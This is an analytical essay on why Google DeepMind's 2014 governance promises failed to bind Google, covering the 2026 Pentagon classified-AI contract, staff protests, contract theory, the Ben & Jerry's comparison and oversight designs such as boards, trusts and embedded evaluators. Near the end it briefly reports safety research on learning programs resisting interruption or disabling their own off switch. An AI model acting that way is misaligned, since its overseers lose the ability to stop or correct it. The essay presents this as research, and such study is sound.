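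In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that Google had signed a contract in 2014 ruling out military use, and that militaries including those of the United States and Israel now bought DeepMind's technology. Perrigo suggested that Hassabis might have compromised to get the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis said. He did not dispute Perrigo's description of the contract. He said the company had updated things partly because the world had become "a much more dangerous place" in which nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He added that working with governments would help Google serve other regulated industries, such as banking and health care.

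Hassabis then argued that anybody could already download powerful models such as DeepSeek or Llama, which he said were nearly as good as the best private ones, and use them for anything. He distinguished this commodity technology from work that Google would do specially for governments, where it planned to concentrate on cyber defence and biosecurity. He said that helping with those was arguably a moral duty.

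The danger he described is a serious reason for a company in a democracy to work with its armed forces, but a weaker reason to delete the weapons exclusion, because Google could have defended computer networks and prepared for epidemics under the 2018 principles. His point about downloadable models can also be used to argue for refusing military work. If a free model is good enough for a military task, the military can manage without Gemini, and if only Gemini is good enough, Google's refusal would make a difference.

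Hassabis also told Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He had some grounds for this, since the 2018 principles already included a test that weighed benefits against harms. But they also ruled out certain uses regardless of the benefits. Suppose an army wanted a program to choose targets for missiles, and Google's reviewers decided that its accuracy would, on balance, save lives. Google would have had to refuse under the 2018 rules but could accept under the 2025 rules. Turner, then a research scientist at the laboratory, pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where, he says, many colleagues expressed disappointment.

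### "Any lawful government purpose"

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200m each with several AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It then pressed them to make their models available on classified networks without the restrictions they place on ordinary customers. Military staff use those networks for work that includes planning missions and targeting weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon wanted the companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models.

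This is less restrictive than it sounds, because American law has not caught up with what AI can do. Government agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers. An agency could buy location records from millions of phones, combine them with shopping and social media data, and have a model write a profile of each owner, which a human staff could never do for a whole population. Legal experts told Nolan that this would amount to mass surveillance of Americans and is currently lawful, even though the Constitution and several statutes appear to forbid such surveillance.

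Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and Musk's xAI accepted the new standard.

Google's staff learned that their own company was negotiating. On Monday 27 April 2026, hundreds of them published a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The signatories wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to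 refuse classified military work*, they also argued that because a classified network has no connection to the outside world, Google could not watch for misuse there as it can with other customers and would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances.

Hours later The Information reported that Google had reached a deal. Google may have signed the deal before the letter came out, in which case the letter addressed a decision the company had already made. Google soon confirmed the agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

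The contract's existence is certain, but its terms are known from leaks. The Information cited one unnamed person, and Reuters could not verify the account. Later reports relied on other unnamed people who described the same standard for permitted use, and Google's public statements did not contradict them. By these accounts, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

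The sentence about surveillance and weapons has several weaknesses. "Should not" expresses a wish, whereas a contract meant to forbid something would normally use "shall not" or "may not". "Domestic" leaves out surveillance of foreigners. The reported wording does not define "appropriate" oversight, so a soldier who approves a list of targets at a glance might count. Experts told Nolan that the passage puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Even if it did, Google would have trouble discovering a breach on a network it cannot see.

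OpenAI's terms seem somewhat tighter. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's contract. He warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might weaken the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

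| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All lawful use" | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | "Should not be used for"; experts see no enforceable duty | Some guarantee on domestic surveillance, in the published part | Insisted on keeping its restrictions |
| Safety filters | Must help adjust them at the government's request | Says it keeps "full discretion" | No agreement on the new terms |
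| What followed | Staff letter, resignations, union drive | Customer boycotts; Altman apologised and promised to renegotiate | "Supply chain risk" label; lawsuit |

Google's fullest explanation appears in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. A spokesperson listed uses such as logistics, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson said Google was giving the government API access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", which lets government software send requests to the models, and called this a responsible way to support national security. The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

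Most military use of Gemini will probably be as routine as the uses the spokesperson listed. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about precedent, because a company that has accepted these terms for today's models will find it hard to demand stricter ones for more capable models later. The appeal to industry standards is less convincing, because a Pentagon contract had included Anthropic's restrictions only a few months earlier, and Google helped make "all lawful use" the standard by agreeing to it.

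Google turns down some military work. Tom's Hardware reported that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100m Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. The reviewers had a specific weapon to consider in that case, but under the general agreement the Pentagon can find new uses for Gemini without proposing a project to Google, so they may never hear of the uses that would trouble them most.

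### Turner's counterproposal

Alex Turner had tried for months to prevent the deal. Most of what follows is his own account, and the executives he criticises have not published theirs. In January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February, he turned to the military negotiations.

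Turner reasoned that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not Jeff Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge. He collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition to Dean. He also persuaded Dean to sign an amicus brief (a written argument to a court from outside the case) supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief and the memory of Project Maven had made some officials reluctant to depend on Google.

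Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal, which he says experts in military and surveillance law praised. Its contract language ruled out uses such as targeting without human control but allowed others, such as missile defence. A seven-person review body, including two people from Google's cloud business, would examine sensitive contracts. It could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not block it. If Pichai overruled the body, all of Google's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report, and he could not dissolve the body without notice. Turner was trying to fix a weakness of DeepMind's earlier panels, which Google could ignore or close with little consequence.

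Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but Turner says the senior staff never answered him. He learned of the Pentagon deal late one night from a Signal group chat. He left Google DeepMind on 9 June without another job.

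Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that he never made the threat. That inference is shaky, because Dean might have made the threat and failed to move Pichai, who had to consider Google's other government business and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Turner himself concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so his proposal could probably have done no more than keep Google out of a bad contract.

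His charge that the signatories broke their 2018 pledge is stronger, though still arguable. Selling a general-purpose model to an army is different from building a weapon, and no public evidence shows that anyone has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon. But Hassabis and Dean had promised not to "support" such weapons, and Google gave up its power to refuse when it signed the contract. Neither man has explained publicly how the contract fits the pledge.

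### Resignations and a union

Other employees protested in public. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at the laboratory, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he felt "incredibly ashamed". René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google, resigned over the deal. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to the company's existing military contracts and was not acting on fears of an AI apocalypse. The BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), found several more people who had resigned or were preparing to.

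These departures were a small loss to a company of Google's size. The letter to Pichai had about a thousand signatures by early May, and Google answered with a memo to staff saying it "proudly" works with the military. A similar protest had succeeded in 2018. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Project Maven, said layoffs had since weakened employees' position. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. The company never announced the contract to staff, so some had not heard of it.

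A group in London tried a method with more legal force: union recognition, which would require the company to negotiate with the union on their behalf. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind who voted supported seeking it. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries. Only existing union members took part, so the vote does not show how much support they had in the laboratory as a whole. On 19 May, management declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

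The talks went badly, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, says the law would oblige the company to respect the result. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

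*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon, covering about 1,200 people in London. WIRED had put the number at about 1,000. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that would let armies automate killing. Winning a ballot would not give them that right. According to management's statement in Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, the recognition it declined in May covered bargaining on "pay, hours and holiday". The union would have to persuade Google to discuss military work as well, or use its bargaining power on pay to get concessions on other issues. It would still have an advantage over the safety board and the health panel, because Google could not simply close it.

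### Hassabis gives up running the laboratory

Google DeepMind was also falling behind its competitors. Gemini had briefly led the industry in late 2025, but by the following summer Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead again, and Google had missed several deadlines for its next large model. Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April to move faster, according to one person cited in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

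On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running the laboratory. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. In a memo quoted by 9to5Google (2026), Hassabis wrote that the change would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai said that Hassabis could now give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI.

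Three engineers told Nolan they saw a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied this, and its spokesperson said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and the laboratory would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy".

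Kavukcuoglu was an insider who had worked at DeepMind for 13 years. He had also been more involved than Hassabis in recent model releases, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Late products are enough to explain why Pichai wanted him in charge. Whatever the motive, the change affected the laboratory's independence, because it no longer had a chief executive of its own and the last founder to run it had moved to a post whose powers Google had not spelled out. Hassabis became chairman of a unit within Google, and nobody has described a board that he would lead and could call to a vote.

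Jeff Dean left on the same day to start a company called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Alphabet invested in it and agreed to supply computing power. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest. The arrangement resembles, on a much smaller scale, what DeepMind's founders had wanted from Alphabet. Alphabet had little to lose by supporting a new company, whereas an independent DeepMind would have taken the core of its AI business. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, but acknowledged that no public evidence connected it to the Pentagon contract.

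A few weeks later Google moved about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility from the laboratory to its global affairs group, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the change to early September. Some employees feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes similar worries about the team's access.

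There is a reasonable case for moving reviewers out of the department whose work they review, since they no longer answer to the people trying to release a model on time. But global affairs is an odd place to put them, because its job is to defend Google to governments, and a finding that a model is dangerous makes that job harder. Google had also argued for the opposite arrangement two years earlier, in 2024, when it moved responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*.

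By then Hassabis was looking for safeguards outside the company. In July 2026, shortly before he stepped down as chief executive, he proposed a standards body for the AI industry. He had told Perrigo the year before that the world needed international standards for how companies build AI systems, what goals they give them and how they use them. Shared standards could address a weakness of the 2014 promises, which restrained only one company. A laboratory loses less by delaying a dangerous model if its rivals have to delay theirs, but this works only if someone can make the rivals comply.

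## Why the promises did not bind Google

Nobody is known to have sued Google over the end of the 2014 promises. Some of what happened may have been bad faith, but economists have an explanation that works even if everyone who signed in 2014 was sincere. Every contract leaves some matters unsettled, and whoever owns the assets gets to decide them.

### What a contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguished specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that a second run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this right to control every use of an asset that the owner has not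 signed away.

Nobody can write a list of specific rights so complete that it leaves the owner nothing to decide. Real contracts "are poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things", as Hart (2017) put it in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his Nobel lecture in economics.

This problem was unusually hard for DeepMind's lawyers. When they drafted the terms, the company's best program played Atari games, and nobody could have listed the uses of a model that writes software, translates documents and summarises intelligence reports. The military ban avoided part of this difficulty by forbidding a whole purpose instead of listing uses. But a broad ban still depends on words whose meaning can change, as the meaning of "coming out of DeepMind" did when DeepMind merged with Google Brain. No reported term covers a merger, and if the contract had no such term, the decision belonged to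 Google.

Grossman and Hart also explain why a buyer can't make an enforceable promise to leave a company alone except when interference would help. The contract would have to describe the occasions for interfering, and residual rights are the powers that nobody managed to describe in advance. Non-interference was therefore the hardest of the DeepMind founders' requests to put in a contract.

*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrows ownership to one power, the power to exclude other people from an asset. Someone who needs a machine to do his job will try to please whoever controls access to it, so control of machines brings some control of people. An owner can also dismiss one person and keep the rest of the firm, whereas a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. In 2013 Google could only deal with DeepMind as a whole or not at all.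 By August 2026 Pichai could replace the head of the laboratory and keep the computers, the code and the other researchers.

The theory was meant to explain when one firm should buy another, and it assumes that the two sides can always renegotiate and reach the best deal for themselves. But a dangerous AGI would mostly harm people outside the negotiation. Google and DeepMind could have agreed to drop a safety rule because both gained from dropping it, and the theory would not count that as a failure. Hart also concedes that other economists have designed contracts that would, in principle, make ownership unnecessary. He knows of nobody who uses them, and concludes that people are less rational than his early models assumed. The basic point still holds, because somebody has to decide whatever a contract does not cover, and that is usually the owner.

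### Five questions about the reported terms

How well a promise binds an owner depends on who can enforce it, what triggers it, who sits on the body that oversees it, what those people are entitled to know, and whether outsiders can see a breach. DeepMind's terms, as reported, were weak on all five, though the military ban applied from the first day.

According to Hodson, the Review Agreement was between DeepMind and Google. After the sale, Google was DeepMind's sole shareholder and could replace the directors who would decide whether DeepMind took Google to court, so in practice it controlled both sides of the contract. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed in their own names, but they worked for Google and were waiting for their earn-outs, which Alphabet had delayed by two years, according to a source close to the company who spoke to Hodson. Since 1999, English law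 has let the parties to a contract give an outsider, such as a charity, the right to enforce it, but no account of the 2014 deal mentions an outsider with that right.

The Review Agreement was to take effect when DeepMind created AGI. Contracts that transfer control when a specified event occurs can work well. Hart describes research on start-ups whose investors take over the board if earnings fall below an agreed figure. Both sides can check earnings in the accounts, but no comparable number exists for AGI. If the contract had defined AGI as a system that matches an average professional in 100 listed occupations, Google could have sold a system that did so in 95, and it would have had a strong incentive to dispute the other five.

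Even a perfect definition of AGI would have left the earlier decisions to Google. Before AGI arrived, Google decided how large the safety team was, which customers could use the models, and whether the laboratory stayed separate from the rest of the company, all without having to say it was breaking the Review Agreement. A panel that took control afterwards would find the technology already built into Google's search engine and running on the Pentagon's classified networks. It would have to withdraw a product that many people depended on, which is much harder than stopping a sale before it happens.

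The founders could have asked for earlier triggers, such as a training run above a certain size or the first sale to a new kind of customer. These are easier to check than AGI, but they would have given the panel a say in Google's ordinary business. Google would presumably have refused or wanted a lower price.

The board's membership gave little protection either. Board members can refuse an owner much more easily if it cannot dismiss them. The founders reportedly sat on the board, but Google could fire any of them from their jobs. The outsiders known to have attended the 2015 meeting had no reported vote or fixed term.

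The accounts also don't mention any right for the board to inspect DeepMind's work or receive regular reports. Grossman and Hart suggest in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right. If so, a board whose contract doesn't mention access to information sees only what the managers choose to show it.

Outsiders could not hold Google to its promises because they did not know the text or who sat on the board. Researchers who knew more had signed what Hodson calls stringent non-disclosure agreements. This secrecy prevented a kind of pressure that worked elsewhere in the company. In 2018, Google's staff knew what Project Maven was and protested until Google let the contract lapse. When Google deleted its published exclusion of weapons in 2025, anybody could compare the old text with the new, whereas even the date the 2014 ban ended is unknown. Publishing the 2014 promises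 would not have been enough to bind Google, as the 2025 deletion shows, but Google would at least have had to explain the change to people who could read what it had promised.

### How DeepMind lost its bargaining power

Hart and Moore use the example of a luxury yacht to show that a person's share of a deal depends on how many others can stop him from using his skill. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a rich customer, and any competent skipper can steer the boat. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives the chef 80, so he loses 20 and has no reason to learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef and the customer split the 240 between themselves. The chef gets 120 and gains 20 from the training.

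The example depends on there being no other yachts nearby. In late 2013 DeepMind had an alternative to Google, because Facebook also wanted to buy it. Google could get neither the company nor its staff without the founders' agreement. The founders would never again have such a strong bargaining position.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind's shares and intellectual property and became the researchers' ultimate employer. From then on the founders needed Google's permission to use their own code, and they needed more of its money each year. DeepMind lost £282m in 2017 and earned only £54m from its work for other Alphabet companies.

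Google had not bought the researchers themselves, though. Hart points out that buying a coal mine is worth little if only its current manager can run it, because the manager can still threaten to leave. DeepMind's scientists were in a similar position. Many felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought Google would rather employ them at a distance than lose them to Facebook or Apple. The threat that the scientists would leave gave the founders back some of the power they had sold.

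Once they had left, though, the researchers would have had no influence over what Google did with their work. The threat to leave also suited some demands better than others. A researcher who wants more pay can get it from a rival, but one who objected to the Pentagon's terms in 2026 gained little by moving to OpenAI, which had accepted the same standard for permitted use. By then the unit also included Google Brain's researchers, so the original DeepMind group was easier to replace.

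The founders had the most bargaining power just before they signed, but they needed the promises most after the sale, when they had little of it left. A good contract would have let them keep some of that power, but theirs seems to have relied on Google still wanting what it had wanted in 2013.

### An ice-cream company with a better contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, who founded the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 1978, negotiated a much stronger arrangement when the food and household goods maker Unilever bought the company in 2000. They wanted to protect its political campaigning. The published merger agreement, quoted in the ice-cream maker's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022), created an independent board with "primary responsibility for safeguarding the integrity of the essential elements" of the brand. The board also looked after the company's social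 mission. Unilever could remove an independent director only on stated grounds, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026).

These powers applied at once, covered ordinary decisions and belonged to people whom Unilever could not easily dismiss. Journalists could read the terms and see when the two sides disagreed about them. In a letter reported by Fortune (2025), Greenfield credited the agreement with more than 20 years in which Ben & Jerry's spoke freely about peace and human rights. He is not neutral about a contract he negotiated, but he was not simply praising it, because the same letter said that this independence was now lost.

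The first serious conflict came in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever, its parent company, responded by selling the brand's trademark rights in Israel to a local business that kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever in July 2022. The case ended in a settlement in which Unilever promised to "respect and acknowledge" the board's primary responsibility, according to Ben & Jerry's later complaint, *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al*. But the sale stood, and Unilever's ownership of the trademarks had allowed it to get round the board's decision.

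In a second lawsuit, filed in 2024, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of suppressing its statements on Gaza and, later, its planned criticism of President Trump, and of forcing out a chief executive who supported the campaigning. Unilever denied censorship and said he had resigned voluntarily. In 2025 it moved its ice-cream business into a separate company, Magnum. BNN Bloomberg pointed out that the 2000 agreement had no provision for what would happen to the board if Unilever sold the brand. The change of owner therefore exposed the kind of gap that Grossman and Hart describe.

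In December 2025 the company announced new rules for its board, including a nine-year limit on directors' terms that counted years already served. Three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, became ineligible. By late January 2026 six of the eight members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Ben & Jerry's (2025), now under Magnum's control, said in a press release that the changes matched the merger agreement and standard codes of corporate governance. The departed directors called the changes a purge. The agreement restricted the removal of directors, but the new eligibility rule had much the same effect as removing them.

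On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors could not sue on the company's behalf (Stempel 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). He accepted that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, but found that the agreement listed the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include this one (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors had argued that this reading would make their "primary" authority meaningless. They can still contest the eligibility rules and sue in their own right over missed payments.

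Five days after the ruling, the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Cohen argued that it had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson told Wells-Spackman (*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026) that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation had lost its funding and planned to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court helped it.

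The founders of Ben & Jerry's got far more from their contract than DeepMind's did. For about two decades the board made decisions that the public could see, and Unilever had to answer for its conduct in court. The contract's weakest part was enforcement. To strengthen it, the agreement could have given the directors an explicit right to sue on the company's behalf, set aside money for their lawyers and bound any later owner. But Ben & Jerry's was a favourable case for such a contract, because although its political statements might annoy Unilever's customers, Unilever never relied on it for the future of its whole business.

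### Boards, trustees and resident evaluators

OpenAI's board, unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, could act without going to court. A nonprofit controlled the company, and on 17 November 2023 its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13bn, offered jobs to anybody who left. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

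This design was much better than the Review Agreement on enforcement and timing, since the board could act at any time without waiting for AGI. But it left the board poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors also gave the public and the staff little explanation, which made it harder for anyone to take their side. The threat of a mass departure helped the chief executive defeat the board, as it had earlier helped DeepMind's founders resist Google.

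Anthropic's answer, described in 2023, is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. This improves on DeepMind's arrangement mainly in who oversees the company and how they can enforce their view, since the trustees can elect directors rather than having to persuade a judge. The trust's power also does not depend on a declaration of AGI. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, which would matter most if the trustees wanted something very expensive.

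The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 can see unfinished work and tell the public about it, which is where DeepMind's safety board was weakest. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which set the scope of each one's work and let OpenAI request delays in publication. The evaluators do not decide whether a company releases a model, so a board, a regulator or an alarmed public would have to act on their findings.

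### Whether any design would have held

A sceptic could say that better-drafted promises would have made no difference. OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated within a week. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. After ChatGPT, Google thought its main business was in danger, and a panel that blocked Gemini would have faced opposition from the company's shareholders, most of its managers and perhaps the American government.

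This argument is convincing for a fully developed AGI. If a system were worth $100bn a year to Google and a court could award only $5bn in damages, Google would have a strong reason to break the contract and pay. Judges can sometimes order a company to honor a contract, but a government that wanted the system badly enough could change the law to override any private agreement.

This explanation is much less convincing for the years before 2022, when the pressure was low but the promises were already weak. Neither ChatGPT nor the Pentagon explains why the safety board apparently stopped meeting after August 2015, or why the founders and Google did not publish the members' names or give them a right to see the research.

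A safeguard can also be worth having even if it is temporary. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for about 21 years before its first serious break. An agreement signed in 2014 would have had to last 14 years to reach 2028, the year by which Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving. The pressure on DeepMind was far greater, so there is little reason to expect its agreement would have lasted as long as Ben & Jerry's, but even delaying a break by a few years would have kept overseers in place for decisions that Google made alone. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 shows that a company can keep to a limit despite considerable harm to itself, although its own leaders chose to do so without an outside panel forcing them.

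The theory of ownership suggests a stronger design than any promise. The founders could have sold Google a large share of the profits and a licence to use DeepMind's inventions, while a separate body kept the voting shares and control of the most capable systems. Google would then have needed that body's agreement to use those systems, and the body could have refused without suing anyone. Google might have paid much less for DeepMind on these terms, or declined to buy it.

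## Whether the promises justified the sale

The sale could have been justified even with a weak contract, because the founders also got Google's money and computers, which might have done enough good to make up for the promises that failed. But those resources might instead have done harm by bringing a dangerous technology closer before anybody knew how to control it.

### What Google paid for

DeepMind raised $25m from investors in 2013, its last year of independence, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentator's essay that draws on Hassabis's biography. More than half of it came from the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. In 2017 the company lost more than $25m a month on average.

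BNN Bloomberg reported that DeepMind lost £302m in 2017 and £470m in 2018, when it owed its owner £883m. (Hodson gives £282m for 2017; one figure may be before tax and the other after.) BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) reported that the loss reached £477m in 2019 and that Google waived repayment of £1.1bn it had lent the laboratory. Losses for the three years totalled about £1.25bn, three times what Google had reportedly paid for the company.

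DeepMind spent most of the money on staff. In 2019 it spent £468m on staff and related costs and had around 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. That is roughly £470,000 per employee. Leading researchers could ask for more than $1m a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them.

DeepMind made its first profit in 2020, after its revenue tripled in a year. The company gave no specific reason for the jump, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentions a suggestion of creative accounting. The profits mean little because Alphabet decides what DeepMind earns and much of what it spends. According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, which also employed its entire workforce. Its expenses fell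 by £277m that year because the rest of the group charged it less.

| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | £302m loss |
| 2018 | £103m | £470m loss |
| 2019 | £266m | £477m loss |
| 2020 | £826m | £44m profit |
| 2023 | £1,527m | £113m profit |
| 2024 | £1,325m | £174m profit |

DeepMind declared a £175m dividend for 2023, which went back to the group that had supplied its revenue. Its directors still relied on Google's written assurance that it would support the company for another twelve months. The figures for 2017 to 2019 are therefore the best guide to how much funding DeepMind would have needed from elsewhere, though even they leave out whatever Google supplied below cost.

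### What came of it

AlphaGo's victory in 2016 came a decade earlier than experts had predicted, according to Hodson. It depended on computing power as well as cleverness, since the program needed the equivalent of thousands of years of human play to learn Go. A successor taught itself chess in nine hours and became the strongest player ever. But DeepMind's programs were narrower than they looked. Its *Breakout* player would have failed if somebody had moved the bat slightly higher on the screen.

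AlphaFold was more useful. A protein is a long chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the list of molecules in the chain. It beat its competitors in December 2018, and a later version brought Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of this work, was seeking a valuation of up to $50bn in October 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* (Koopman, 2026). That is about ninety times what Google paid for DeepMind, though investors may not agree to it.

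DeepMind also published safety research. In 2016 its researchers worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to stop a learning program from resisting interruption. In 2017 they released small grid-shaped test worlds in which a program could earn a high score by doing something its designers would not want, such as disabling its own off switch.

Legg also helped write a 2017 paper, with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, on teaching a program a goal that nobody can write down as a score:

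1. The program tries something, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network learns to predict which clips people will prefer.
3. The program trains to please this second network, and the person judges new clips as its behaviour changes.

The researchers used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Legg had worried about machines that pursue badly specified goals, and the method was a real advance on that problem. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so the paper helped start the commercial race as well as making AI easier to direct.

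None of this early safety work needed hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A small independent laboratory could have done it, and some of the researchers worked for one. Google's money mattered more for safety research on the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to train. But DeepMind would have had less need to study these models if companies had built them more slowly.

### How much the sale sped up AI

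DeepMind's direct contribution to the pace of AI progress was probably smaller than its spending suggests. It bet on reinforcement learning, mostly in games, while large language models set off the present race. Huxiu reports that Hassabis thought little of language models. The transformer, the neural network design those models depend on, came from researchers elsewhere in Google in 2017. So for some years Google was funding DeepMind to pursue an approach that turned out to be slower. Part of that work proved useful later, since companies now use reinforcement learning heavily to train language models to solve math and programming problems.

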